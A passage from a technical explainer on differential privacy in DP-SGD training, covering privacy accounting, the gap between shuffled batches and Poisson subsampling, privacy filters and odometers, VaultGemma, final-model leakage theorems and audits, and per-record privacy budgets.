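| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 9% |
| 400 | 2 | 2 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 37% |

The formula overstates ε a little. For Gaussian noise, we can calculate ε exactly, because 100 steps with σ = 10 reveal as much as a single measurement in which the record causes a shift of one standard deviation. Both columns give proven upper bounds on ε for the same run, but the exact one is tighter.

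The last column comes from the same calculation but is far more reassuring than ε, because a single pair of ε and δ leaves out much of what the analysis establishes. On its own, a guarantee of ε = 5.3 would allow a true positive rate of more than 99% at a false positive rate of 1%.

### What the total covers

These calculations need only the noise multiplier, the number of steps and δ, not the training data, so a developer can do them before training starts. The total would be the same for patients' notes as for weather reports. It bounds the privacy loss for the most exposed record in the worst-case dataset, assuming an observer sees every step. It therefore may be much too high for someone who sees only the final model. It also can't show which record is at risk, because that would require a separate total for each record.

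Ordinary training adds no noise, so σ is 0 and 1/(2σ²) has no finite value. An observer who knows the rest of the batch can calculate the exact update with and without the record, then compare both with the actual update to tell whether the record was included.

A little noise makes the total finite but still too large to be useful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 on invented facts at several noise levels. A noise multiplier of 0.1 gave ε = 1,311, while 0.5 gave 30 and 1.0 gave 6. When the total is infinite or enormous, this method can't rule out that a run leaks everything, though the run may leak much less.

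### How random batches lower the cost

In the worked budget, the record was in every batch. In real training, a record is in only a small share of the batches, which lowers the privacy loss if the observer doesn't know which ones. Poisson subsampling includes each record in each step's batch independently, with a fixed probability q.

Suppose an outcome is twice as likely if a record is in the batch, and the record's chance of being in the batch, q, is 1%. With the record in the dataset, the outcome is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 times as likely as without it. Random sampling reduces the privacy loss from 0.69 to about 0.01.

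Sampling helps much less with rare outcomes. An outcome that is 10,000 times as likely with the record in the batch is still about 101 times as likely after sampling. A measure that covers every outcome with one number can therefore fail to reflect the benefit of sampling. One such measure is Gaussian differential privacy, which expresses privacy loss as a shift in standard deviations. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that a sampled step has a privacy loss of 1/σ on this measure, however small the sampling rate q is.

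Developers add up privacy loss with programs called privacy accountants. Some record the Rényi divergence at several orders, and newer ones compute the full distribution of the privacy loss. Chua and colleagues compared the two kinds on a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, in which each record was in one batch on average. The Rényi accountant gave an ε of at most 3.43, and the full distribution gave at most 1.96. If the observer knew which batch each record was in, ε would be about 11.

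### When the code shuffles

Most training code still shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size instead of using Poisson subsampling, according to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026). Developers shuffle because picking records at random is slow when the data doesn't fit in memory, and because modern hardware works best with fixed batch sizes. Many of them report the ε for Poisson subsampling even though they shuffled. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD did the same, to make the analysis easier.

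A privacy guarantee calculated for Poisson subsampling can be false if the model was trained on shuffled batches. For the run with σ = 0.5, Chua and colleagues proved that ε is above 10.99 with shuffled batches, compared with at most 1.96 for Poisson subsampling. Shuffling gave almost no more protection than processing the records in a known order. With σ = 1.3, ε was above 0.26 with shuffled batches and below 0.031 with Poisson subsampling.

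The fixed batch size causes the problem. A batch that contains the target record has room for one fewer of the other records, so the other records' gradients can help reveal which batch contains the target. Under Poisson subsampling, which batches the other records are in doesn't depend on where the target is.

These lower bounds come from a dataset that Chua and colleagues designed to be as unfavourable as possible. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) attacked models from real training runs that used shuffled batches. On a small classifier of clothing images with a reported ε of 1.0, their attack demonstrated a leakage of 3.46 when batches had 100 records, so the reported guarantee did not apply to that software.

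With batches of 1,000, the attack demonstrated only 0.96, which neither confirms nor refutes the guarantee. Many of the violations appeared only when batches were small and attackers could insert their own gradients, but differential privacy is supposed to hold in those conditions too.

Some code shuffles even less thoroughly, for instance by forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order. Annamalai and colleagues demonstrated a leakage of 1.00 for this version when the reported ε was 0.1. They found this or another incomplete form of shuffling in 2.6% of public code repositories for ordinary machine learning, which matters because developers often add DP-SGD to existing training code.

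One remedy is to make the code match the analysis. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do Poisson subsampling on large datasets. The program pads batches that are too small and trims those that are too large, so the hardware always receives batches of the same size. The paper also shows that the gap persists over several passes through the data.

Another remedy, random allocation, uses each record in exactly k of the t training steps, chosen at random and independently of all other records. Batch sizes then vary, which removes the leak that fixed sizes cause. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) reports that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation gives slightly better guarantees than Poisson subsampling at nearly all settings. Calculating these guarantees accurately used to be slow, sometimes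 taking more than an hour. In one example, the paper's method took 0.012 seconds for the main part of the calculation and lowered the proved ε from 0.985 to 0.92.

### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a developer plans to train for the 400 steps in the worked budget but stops after 100 because the model is already good enough. They can certainly report ε = 11.6, the value for all 400 steps, since stopping early only withholds later updates. It is less clear whether they can report ε = 5.3, the value for 100 steps.

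The formula that gives 5.3 applies when the developer fixes the number of steps in advance. After that many steps, the privacy loss exceeds the calculated ε with probability at most δ. But the loss rises and falls during the run, and the developer chose when to stop by looking at results connected to it. This gives many opportunities to stop when the loss is unusually high, and the probability that it exceeds the calculated ε at some point during the run can be greater than δ.

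With no planned maximum the problem is worse. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking noisy questions about a dataset until an answer passes some threshold. This could go on indefinitely, so no ε fixed in advance would be valid. They propose two tools for such situations:

- A **privacy filter** is a rule that halts a process before its total privacy loss passes a limit fixed in advance. The developer chooses the limit, and the filter determines how long training can continue.
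- A **privacy odometer** is a running upper bound on privacy loss that is valid at whatever moment one reads it. The developer doesn't have to choose a limit.

A crude odometer for the budget in the worked example divides δ equally among the 400 steps. Each reading then fails with probability at most δ/400, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The reading after 100 steps is 6.4 instead of 5.3 because the odometer has to allow training to stop at any step.

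Rogers and colleagues build a more efficient odometer by dividing δ among ranges of the accumulated total. Each range is twice as large as the one before, so there are far fewer ranges than steps. They also prove that an odometer's bound must be somewhat looser than a filter's. In the usual formulas for many steps, the main term grows with √(ln(1/δ)). A filter can match this growth, but an odometer needs √(ln(ln(n)/δ)), where n is the number of records. Constants aside, this raises the main term by about 11% for a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, and by about 6% for δ = 10⁻⁹. The increase is at most a factor of about √(ln ln n), and it becomes small when δ is far below 1/n, as δ usually should be.

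The privacy bound for the filter that Rogers and colleagues proposed grew at the right rate, but its large constants made the filter impractical. Whitehouse and colleagues developed a filter without those large constants. It adds up the values of ρ and halts training before the sum passes the limit. The developer can change the noise during training in response to results.

With a limit of ρ = 2, for example, a developer could start with σ = 10, which uses 0.005 of the limit per step, and later switch to σ = 20, which uses 0.00125. The guarantee for the whole run is still ε = 11.6, the same as if they had fixed the schedule in advance. Whitehouse and colleagues also built tighter odometers, though their bounds are still slightly looser if they have to hold at all times.

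A filter's guarantee is also easier to interpret. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that a filter gives ordinary differential privacy with an ε known in advance, whereas an odometer's reading does not.

A filter built from the most exact accountants, which halts training when the calculated distribution of the privacy loss reaches the limit, can fail if the developer adjusts the settings during training. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) show this with a counterexample in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*. After the first step, the developer can take either two steps at σ = 0.5 or one step at σ = 10 and one at σ = 0.1. Each plan would stay within the limit if the developer had fixed it in advance. But the first plan reveals more at some false positive rates and the second at others, so a developer who chooses between them after seeing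 the result of the first step can exceed the limit.

Regehr and colleagues independently found the same flaw and proved that the resulting ε and δ exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows only with powers of logarithms. Filters that add up ρ or Rényi divergences don't have this flaw. It also doesn't affect a developer who fixes the noise and sampling rate in advance, chooses only when to stop, and reports the exact total for the planned maximum.

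A filter could also use the privacy loss that has actually occurred, instead of the settings alone. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) prove that in some processes this permits arbitrarily many more releases under the same guarantee. But simple rules for doing this can break the guarantee, because when the process stops then depends on what it has revealed. A developer who halts a run because one record seems to be leaking may reveal something about that record by doing so.

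### A language model trained this way

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it with DP-SGD from the first step, on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier model, Gemma 2. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training run has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The noise multiplier was 0.614, and training took 100,000 steps. If every sequence had been in every batch, the zCDP formula would give an ε of about 136,000. Random sampling made the actual ε much smaller. The average batch had 517,989 of the roughly 13 billion sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, so each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. The developers first loaded the data in uniform batches but switched to the padded and trimmed form of Poisson subsampling so that the proof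 would apply with as little noise as possible.

The guarantee protects single sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training program split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies of a short document, ε rises to 14 and δ also rises. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that protecting all of a person's data together would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

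They also write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". The proof guarantees less than that, because at ε = 2, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a sequence was in the data could still become 88% sure.

Google also prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether its output matched the next 50. It found no memorized text, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some. This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee but can't prove that the guarantee holds.

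In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. However, it considerably reduces the model's quality. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The first three rows come from the technical report. For the other two, Ramesh and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check what percentage of the claims the real article supported.

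| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google describes the result as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training method, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues therefore included a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma, but with twice as many parameters. It scored 50.3 on the science articles and 49.4 on the AI articles, so most of the gap remained.

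Some loss of knowledge is inherent in the method, because limiting the influence of each record also makes it harder for the model to learn facts that few records contain. Ramesh and colleagues saw this when they trained on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even facts that appeared that often.

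## Whether the final model leaks more the longer it trains

The total privacy loss calculated by composition rises with every step, but the final parameters alone may stop revealing more about a record long before training ends. *Modeling Privacy Erosion* (Shokri, 2021) examines how the privacy loss changes from one iteration to the next when an observer sees only the latest model.

Another training step can increase or decrease the final model's privacy loss. If the record is in the batch, the step adds new evidence about it. Every step also adds fresh noise and changes the parameters in ways that can shrink or magnify the traces of earlier steps. Analyzing the final model's privacy loss requires accounting for the combined effect.

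### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and every batch includes the record. Without the record, each step would be

θ(t+1) = c · θ(t) + noise

and with the record, each step also adds a fixed shift s:

θ(t+1) = c · θ(t) + s + noise

Each step adds fresh noise with variance σ², so σ here is the noise's standard deviation, not the noise multiplier. The step also multiplies any existing gap between two runs by c, before any new shift or noise. On a bowl-shaped loss, c is below 1 because gradient descent pulls both runs towards the bottom.

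An observer who sees every step can subtract c · θ(t) from θ(t+1), which leaves either noise alone or noise plus s. After T steps, the observer has T independent measurements with a combined squared signal-to-noise ratio (squared shift divided by variance) of T · s²/σ².

An observer of the last model sees only the sum of what remains. The shifts add up to s(1 + c + c² + …), with T terms, because the older ones have shrunk. The noise has shrunk too, and its variance is σ²(1 + c² + c⁴ + …). Squaring the first sum and dividing by the second gives

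(1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) · s²/σ²

The middle factor approaches 1 as T grows, so the ratio never exceeds (1 + c)/(1 − c) · s²/σ². At c = 0.9 that limit is 19 · s²/σ², the same ratio an observer would get from seeing 19 steps.

The table uses s/σ = 0.1, which matches the earlier worked budget, and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Steps | ε for an observer of every step | Final model at c = 0.9 is worth | ε for an observer of the final model |
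|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1 step | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 9.2 steps | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 19.0 steps | 1.7 |
| 400 | 10.0 | 19.0 steps | 1.7 |

At c = 1, hiding the path no longer helps. The loss is then linear, so nothing pulls the two runs back together. The final shift is T · s and the variance is T · σ², so the ratio of squared shift to variance is T · s²/σ², the same as for an observer who sees every step.

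### Records that are not in every batch

Now suppose the record takes part only in the first step, and other records supply the rest. Someone who saw that step keeps the evidence permanently, but the trace fades for someone who sees only the final model. At c = 0.9, ten further steps reduce the squared signal-to-noise ratio to 2.6% of its original value. Even at c = 1, it falls to one eleventh, because the shift stays the same while noise from eleven steps accumulates. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) traces this effect, called privacy amplification by iteration, to 2018 work by Vitaly Feldman and colleagues.

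If each step magnifies differences, the trace doesn't fade completely. At c = 1.1, the ratio levels off at about 17% of its original value, however long training continues. Later steps magnify the old shift along with the old noise, so the noise added at each new step matters less and less.

Most real records fall between these cases because training uses them every so often. Suppose c = 1 and a record takes part in every fifth step. An observer who sees all the steps gets T/5 useful measurements of the record. An observer who sees only the final model gets the equivalent of T/25, because the record's total shift is s · T/5 but the noise comes from all T steps. Hiding the intermediate steps therefore reduces the leakage fivefold even without contraction, but the leakage still grows in proportion to T.

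### Theorems for convex losses

Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, prove that the formula from the contraction example gives the exact worst case for models with any number of parameters, under three conditions. Every step must use the whole dataset. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and smooth, meaning its gradient cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The learning rate must be small enough for each step to bring any two runs closer together by a factor of at least c.

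They also have a bound for batches taken in a fixed order, and tested it on regularized logistic regression, a simple classifier with a strongly convex loss, trained on images of handwritten digits. After 50 passes through the data, composition gave a total of ε = 30.5 for all steps, and the final-model bound was 4.3. After 200 passes, the figures were 83.8 and 7.6. The extra training raised test accuracy from 90.1% to 91.4%. Both ε values are proved upper bounds, so a developer who publishes only the last model after 200 passes could report 7.6. The final-model bound was still rising, though much more slowly than the total for all steps.

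Earlier work had shown that the privacy loss levels off, but had not found the exact value. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri proved this in 2021 for training that uses all records at every step. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, extended the result to small batches, again for strongly convex and smooth loss functions. They track a bound on the Rényi divergence through training. A step that uses the record raises the bound by a fixed amount, and a step that skips it divides the bound by a factor greater than 1.

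With a fixed batch order, a record's protection therefore depends on its place in the order. In one of their examples, 50 records are split into 25 batches. After a single pass, the formula gives a record in the first batch about 1/42 of the privacy loss of a record in the last batch, because 24 noisy steps follow the first batch. They note that when training converges within a few passes, the privacy loss under ordinary composition is small and the more delicate analysis isn't needed.

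### Burn-in

Many useful losses are convex without being strongly convex. They never curve downwards, but they may have flat or straight stretches where c = 1, and the one-parameter example suggests that leakage could then grow forever. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that it stops growing if the program also keeps the parameters inside a region of fixed diameter D, by moving them back to the nearest allowed point after every step. For n records, gradients no longer than L and learning rate η, the Rényi divergence grows in proportion to

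min(T, D · n/(L · η))

Up to a constant factor, the loss rises for about Dn/(Lη) steps, the burn-in, and then stays where it is.

Their proof needs to analyze only a late window of steps, because the runs with and without the record are at most D apart when the window opens, whatever happened earlier. Two sources of leakage remain. The record may be used in steps inside the window, and composition can add up the leakage from those steps. The gap of D also leaks information to the extent that the noise inside the window doesn't hide it. A longer window increases the first kind of leakage and decreases the second. The two balance when the window is about as long as the burn-in, and neither depends on how many steps came before the window.

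Altschuler and Talwar also prove a matching lower bound, so this is the true behaviour for a wide range of settings. But the burn-in can be very long. It lasts about 100,000 steps with 10,000 records, gradients no longer than 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a region of diameter 1. With batches of 100, that is 1,000 passes through the data, whereas VaultGemma's training made about four. The burn-in lengthens as the learning rate falls. If the developer lowers the learning rate steadily during training, as many do, the bound keeps rising, though more slowly than the total for all steps.

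For strongly convex losses the burn-in is much shorter, growing only with the logarithm of n, and the parameters don't need a bounded region.

### Losses that hide nothing

The loss of a deep network isn't convex. It has many valleys with ridges between them, and near a ridge a training step can drive two slightly different runs apart, into different valleys. Altschuler and Talwar thought that convexity might be essential for this reason.

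Annamalai partly answered the question by constructing a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the whole trajectory. The best test for someone who sees every step adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios from each step. Annamalai's loss makes gradient descent carry out this calculation. In a one-parameter model, the higher digits of the parameter store the running sum and the lower digits receive the latest update. At each step, the gradient extracts the latest update, computes its likelihood ratio, adds the result to the stored sum and clears the lower digits. Clipping would normally prevent such a large change to the parameter, so the construction spreads the change over many records.

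Anyone who has the last parameter can recover the sum from it. Annamalai ran DP-SGD with this loss 10,000 times in each of several settings, half with the target record and half without, and the measured leakage matched the all-steps bound at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10. These measurements have no confidence intervals, but the conclusion depends mainly on the construction, which rules out any theorem that guarantees a lower ε for the final model under every possible loss. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses people use in practice behave this way.

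In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) independently reached a similar result with a simpler landscape. The record takes part only in the first step, and the direction of the next update depends on which side of a boundary the parameter lands. A batch of B records can move the parameter by up to the clipping threshold C, while the noise in that move has a standard deviation of σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier. When B is large compared with σ, the noise rarely carries the parameter across the boundary, and the attack was as strong after 25 steps as after one. With small batches and a lot of noise, the measured leakage fell at first, then settled at a level above zero.

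This matters for machine unlearning, which aims to remove a record's influence from a model trained on it. One proposed method continues noisy training without the record until its influence fades. Cebere and colleagues point out that in a non-convex model the influence may never disappear completely.

### Bounds for non-convex losses

Some theorems do cover non-convex losses, under other assumptions. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gave the first bounds that level off for a non-convex variant of the algorithm, either by confining the parameters to a bounded region or by adding a regularizer, a term that pulls them back. In *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, Chien and Li (2024) assume only a bounded region and a gradient that changes continuously, so that nearby parameters have similar gradients. Annamalai's loss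 violates the second condition because it rounds the parameter, which makes the gradient jump.

A bounded region makes the privacy loss level off because the runs with and without the record are at most D apart before the last step, so that step's noise always partly hides the gap. But the resulting guarantee may be too weak to be useful. With a learning rate of 0.1, a noise multiplier of 1, a clipping threshold of 1 and batches of 1,000, the last step's noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 per parameter. A gap of 1 is then 10,000 standard deviations, which corresponds to an ε of about 50 million.

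Chien and Li improve on this by spreading the gap over several steps, but they acknowledge that the constants in their bound are large for neural networks because the analysis treats all the parameters as one long list. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also finds a bound that levels off for smooth non-convex losses, but this bound grows with the square of the region's diameter, while the bound for convex losses grows in proportion to the diameter.

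As of October 2026, the theory still depended on these assumptions. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) reviews levelling-off results that all rely on some form of convexity or on a bounded region. The paper's own method adds noise once, before training, and then runs ordinary gradient descent. More steps bring the guarantee closer to a fixed limit instead of using up more of a privacy budget, but the proof requires a strongly convex loss.

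### What attacks on the final model have found

Because researchers can conclude so little about deep networks from the theorems, they have attacked final models directly. Cebere and colleagues let the attacker add a gradient of the maximum permitted length, concentrated in a single parameter. The attacker then checks how far that parameter moved between the start and the end of training. This works well in a large network because real gradients spread over so many parameters that they barely affect the chosen one.

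They inserted the gradient 250 times in each test on small image classifiers. When they inserted it at every step for 250 steps, the lower bound from the attack matched the upper bound from composition. When they inserted it at every fifth step for 1,250 steps, or less often, the lower bound fell below the upper bound, and the gap widened with the interval. The one-parameter example at c = 1 has the same pattern. In that example, the final model would leak as much as 250 of the steps containing the gradient if the gradient appeared at every step, 50 if it appeared at every fifth step, and 10 if it appeared at every twenty-fifth step for 6,250 steps.

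The exact match may be partly luck. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* lists gradient-insertion attacks on final models among the audits that appear to have chosen their thresholds after seeing the results. But the conclusion about records in every batch doesn't depend on the experiment, because the calculation at c = 1 proves that hiding the path doesn't necessarily protect those records.

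The estimate that Steinke and colleagues gave for Gemma 2, known as the linear-loss heuristic, applies the c = 1 case to real training. With constant gradients, the final model contains the sum of the target's contributions plus the sum of all the noise. The heuristic therefore compares two distributions, in units of the clipping threshold:

- with the record: the number of batches that included it, plus noise with standard deviation σ√T
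- without the record: the noise alone

With a 1% sampling rate, a noise multiplier of 1 and 1,000 steps, the record is in about 10 batches and the noise has a standard deviation of about 32, so the average shift is about a third of a standard deviation. After 100,000 steps, the record has been in about 1,000 batches, the noise has a standard deviation of about 316, and the average shift exceeds three standard deviations. The estimate therefore has no burn-in, and leakage grows with training in the long run. Leakage can fall over shorter stretches because every step adds noise but only a few include the record.

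Steinke and colleagues compared the estimate with attacks on an image classifier and on Gemma 2, which they fine-tuned on chat dialogues. For the image tests, they trained 512 models with a canary and 512 without. For Gemma 2, the canaries were tokens that never occur in the dialogues.

| Model | Batch size | Upper bound for all steps | Linear-loss estimate | Lower bound from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
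| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

For Gemma 2, reducing the batch size to 512 raised the proved bound from 8 to 26 but hardly changed the estimate, the attack results or the models' quality. Steinke and colleagues take this as a sign that developers may not need the very large batches that private training normally uses. That is plausible, but a developer who switches to batches of 512 would be relying on the estimate, because the proved guarantee is much weaker.

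Some datasets leak about as much through the final model alone as the estimate suggests. In an artificial test where every record except the one under attack had a gradient of zero, attacks came close to the estimate in all but very short runs. The low attack figures therefore don't show that the estimate is too high.

Others leak more than the estimate. Steinke and colleagues found that the estimate can be too low even in the contraction example when only some of the batches include the record. With three steps, a noise multiplier of 1 and a sampling rate of 10%, the estimate is ε = 2.222, but a regularizer that halves the parameter at every step (c = 0.5) raises the true value to 2.274. In the examples of this kind that they checked, the true value was at most about 3% above the estimate. Much as Annamalai did, they also built models that store the whole training history in their parameters,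 and the true leakage from these models reached the all-steps bound. One version needs no special regularizer, only a purpose-built model and maliciously chosen training data. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, which is reasonable when the developer controls the model and the data but less reassuring when strangers can contribute records.

### What a developer can claim

A developer who trains a deep network with DP-SGD and publishes only the last parameters can claim the ε for all steps as a guarantee, which is 26 for Gemma 2 with batches of 512. They can also report the linear-loss estimate of 6.0 and the 2.0 demonstrated by the attacks they tried, if they label the first as an estimate and the second as a lower bound. They can't claim that further training adds no leakage after some burn-in, because no theorem gives a useful limit on leakage for such a network.

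They can claim more if they train only a convex part of the model. For example, they could freeze a network pretrained on public data and fit a regularized logistic regression on its outputs. The final-model theorems could then apply, but their conditions need checking. Chien and Li note that clipping can break the smoothness that the convex proofs rely on, so the gradient norms should be bounded without clipping.

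Training still needs noise to protect a record, even if the intermediate parameter values are hidden. Without noise in the one-parameter example, an attacker who knew everything except whether the record was used could work that out from the final value alone.

If a checkpoint leaks later, or the developer releases an intermediate version as a product, the bound for all steps still covers everyone, but a claim that assumed a single final model no longer does.

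## Keeping a running total for each record

The bound for all steps holds for every record because it assigns each one the largest privacy loss any record could have. In the worked budget with a noise multiplier of σ = 10, each step added 0.005 to ρ. That figure assumes the record's gradient is as long as the clipping threshold C allows, but many gradients are much shorter. For example, once a model predicts routine blood-pressure notes well, one more such note hardly changes the parameters.

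A gradient of length ‖g‖ shifts the noisy sum by ‖g‖/(σC) standard deviations, so the step's cost to that record is

ρ = ‖g‖² / (2σ²C²)

Because the length is squared, a gradient half as long adds a quarter as much to the record's running total. The table applies this to 400 steps with σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for records that are in every batch.

| Length of the record's gradient | Total ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
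| C at every step | 2 | 11.6 |
| C/2 at every step | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| C for 50 steps, then C/5 | 0.32 | 4.2 |
| C/10 at every step | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The standard analysis gives ε = 11.6 for all four records. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) uses a neighbourhood's average income to illustrate why giving every record the same value is wasteful. If somebody publishes that average with a little noise, leaving out a resident who earns about the average barely changes the result.

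### Costs that depend on the run

A developer can't simply add up these smaller privacy losses, because they aren't known in advance and the usual composition rules apply only to privacy losses fixed before training. The record's gradient at step 50 depends on θ(50), which depends on the noise in all the earlier steps. The only safe value to fix in advance is the privacy loss for a gradient of length C, which is the worst case again.

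Feldman and Zrnic proved that a record's costs can depend on the run, as long as their sum never exceeds a limit B set in advance. They take the probability of everything an observer has seen so far if the record is in the data, and divide it by the probability if the record is not. They then raise this ratio to a power α above 1 and divide the result by e^((α−1) · total), where the total is the sum of the record's costs so far at order α.

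Because of how the cost is defined, the resulting quantity can't grow on average from one step to the next in runs without the record, whatever happened earlier. It starts at 1, so its average at the end is at most 1. Since the total never exceeds B, the average of the ratio itself is at most e^((α−1)B), which means the Rényi divergence of order α is at most B.

### Dropping records that have used up their budget

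This result lets a privacy filter exclude individual records instead of halting the whole process. Before each step, the training program calculates how much privacy loss the step would add for each record and leaves out any record whose total would exceed the limit. In the version for gradient descent, the program shrinks a record's last contribution so that its total exactly reaches the limit.

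With σ = 10 and a limit of ρ = 2, a record with gradients of length C can stay in training for 400 steps, and one with gradients of length C/2 can stay for 1,600. The guarantee is ε = 11.6 however long the run lasts. But the program adds the same noise at every step, so the updates become less useful as fewer records remain.

The privacy loss added to a record's running total must depend only on the record itself and on what the observer has already seen. If record A's loss also depended on whether record B was in the data, B could still affect whether A took part in later steps after B itself had stopped taking part, and information about B would continue to leak through A.

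Feldman and Zrnic tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used all records at every step, because even with random batches, the program would have to compute every record's gradient to benefit from the method. The table shows test accuracy in percent, first with a well-chosen clipping threshold and then with one set too high, at 1.5 times that value (twice for ε = 1.0).

| ε | Good threshold, standard | Good threshold, with dropping | High threshold, standard | High threshold, with dropping |
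|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| 0.5 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| 1.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 95.3 |

With a good threshold, there is little budget left to recover, because the records the model can still learn from tend to use up theirs. The method is more useful when the developer can't tune the threshold, which is common in federated learning.

Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, consider dropping records largely impractical, because the model then forgets what it learned from them. This is compatible with Feldman and Zrnic's assessment, because they trained for only 35 steps beyond the point where the standard method stops, which left the model little time to forget. Records with the longest gradients are also dropped first, so a model trained on a medical dataset might forget rare diseases first.

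Another approach lets people choose their own ε and gives those who want more privacy a lower chance of being in each batch. Kaiser and colleagues found that some people's choices can then raise the privacy risk to others. If the average sampling rate has to stay at 1% and half the people choose budgets that lower theirs to 0.5%, everyone else's has to rise to 1.5%. Each person still gets the ε and δ they chose, but a single (ε, δ) pair only loosely limits an attacker's success, and the change in sampling rates can increase it. A group of participants can exploit this by coordinating their budgets. In tests, this made 62% of the targeted people easier to identify as members of the training set.

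### Measuring each record's cost during a normal run

A developer can also keep individual totals without acting on them. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) leave DP-SGD unchanged and calculate each record's privacy loss at each step. With Poisson subsampling, this loss depends on the sampling rate, the noise and the length of the record's clipped gradient. It has no simple formula, so a program has to compute it numerically.

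Exact totals would be expensive. A record also incurs a cost at steps that skip it, because the observer doesn't know that they did. The program would therefore need the gradient length of every record at every step, although it normally computes gradients only for the batch. Yu and colleagues save work in two ways:

- They measure all the gradient lengths only occasionally, for example three times per pass through the data, and reuse them in between.
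- They round each length to the nearest hundredth of C, so that only 100 different costs can occur.

For 200 passes through CIFAR-10, rounding reduced the number of numerical calculations from ten million to a hundred, and their running time from about seven hours to under three seconds. Yu and colleagues computed exact totals for 1,000 randomly chosen records. The correlation between estimated and exact totals was above 0.99, even when they measured the lengths only once every two passes.

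The totals are still estimates, because a gradient may have grown since the last measurement. Clipping each record's gradient to its last measured length instead of to C removes this estimation error, because no record can then contribute more than the program has counted. The change lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 74.1% to 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.3% to 97.2% on MNIST.

Even exact totals describe only the run that took place, whereas ordinary differential privacy has to cover every run that could have happened. Yu and colleagues hold the observed parameters fixed and calculate each record's privacy loss at each step. Feldman and Zrnic warn that an individual privacy loss provides no formal guarantee by itself, because it depends on the record that needs protection.

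A series of small filters can give a running bound on each record's privacy loss. Each filter has a budget Δ. Whenever the next step would exceed that budget, the program adds Δ to the record's total and starts a new filter. After m full filters, the record's privacy loss is at most mΔ. Each restart leaves a little budget unused, so a small Δ can make the bound looser, while a large Δ makes the running total coarse.

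### Which records have the highest totals

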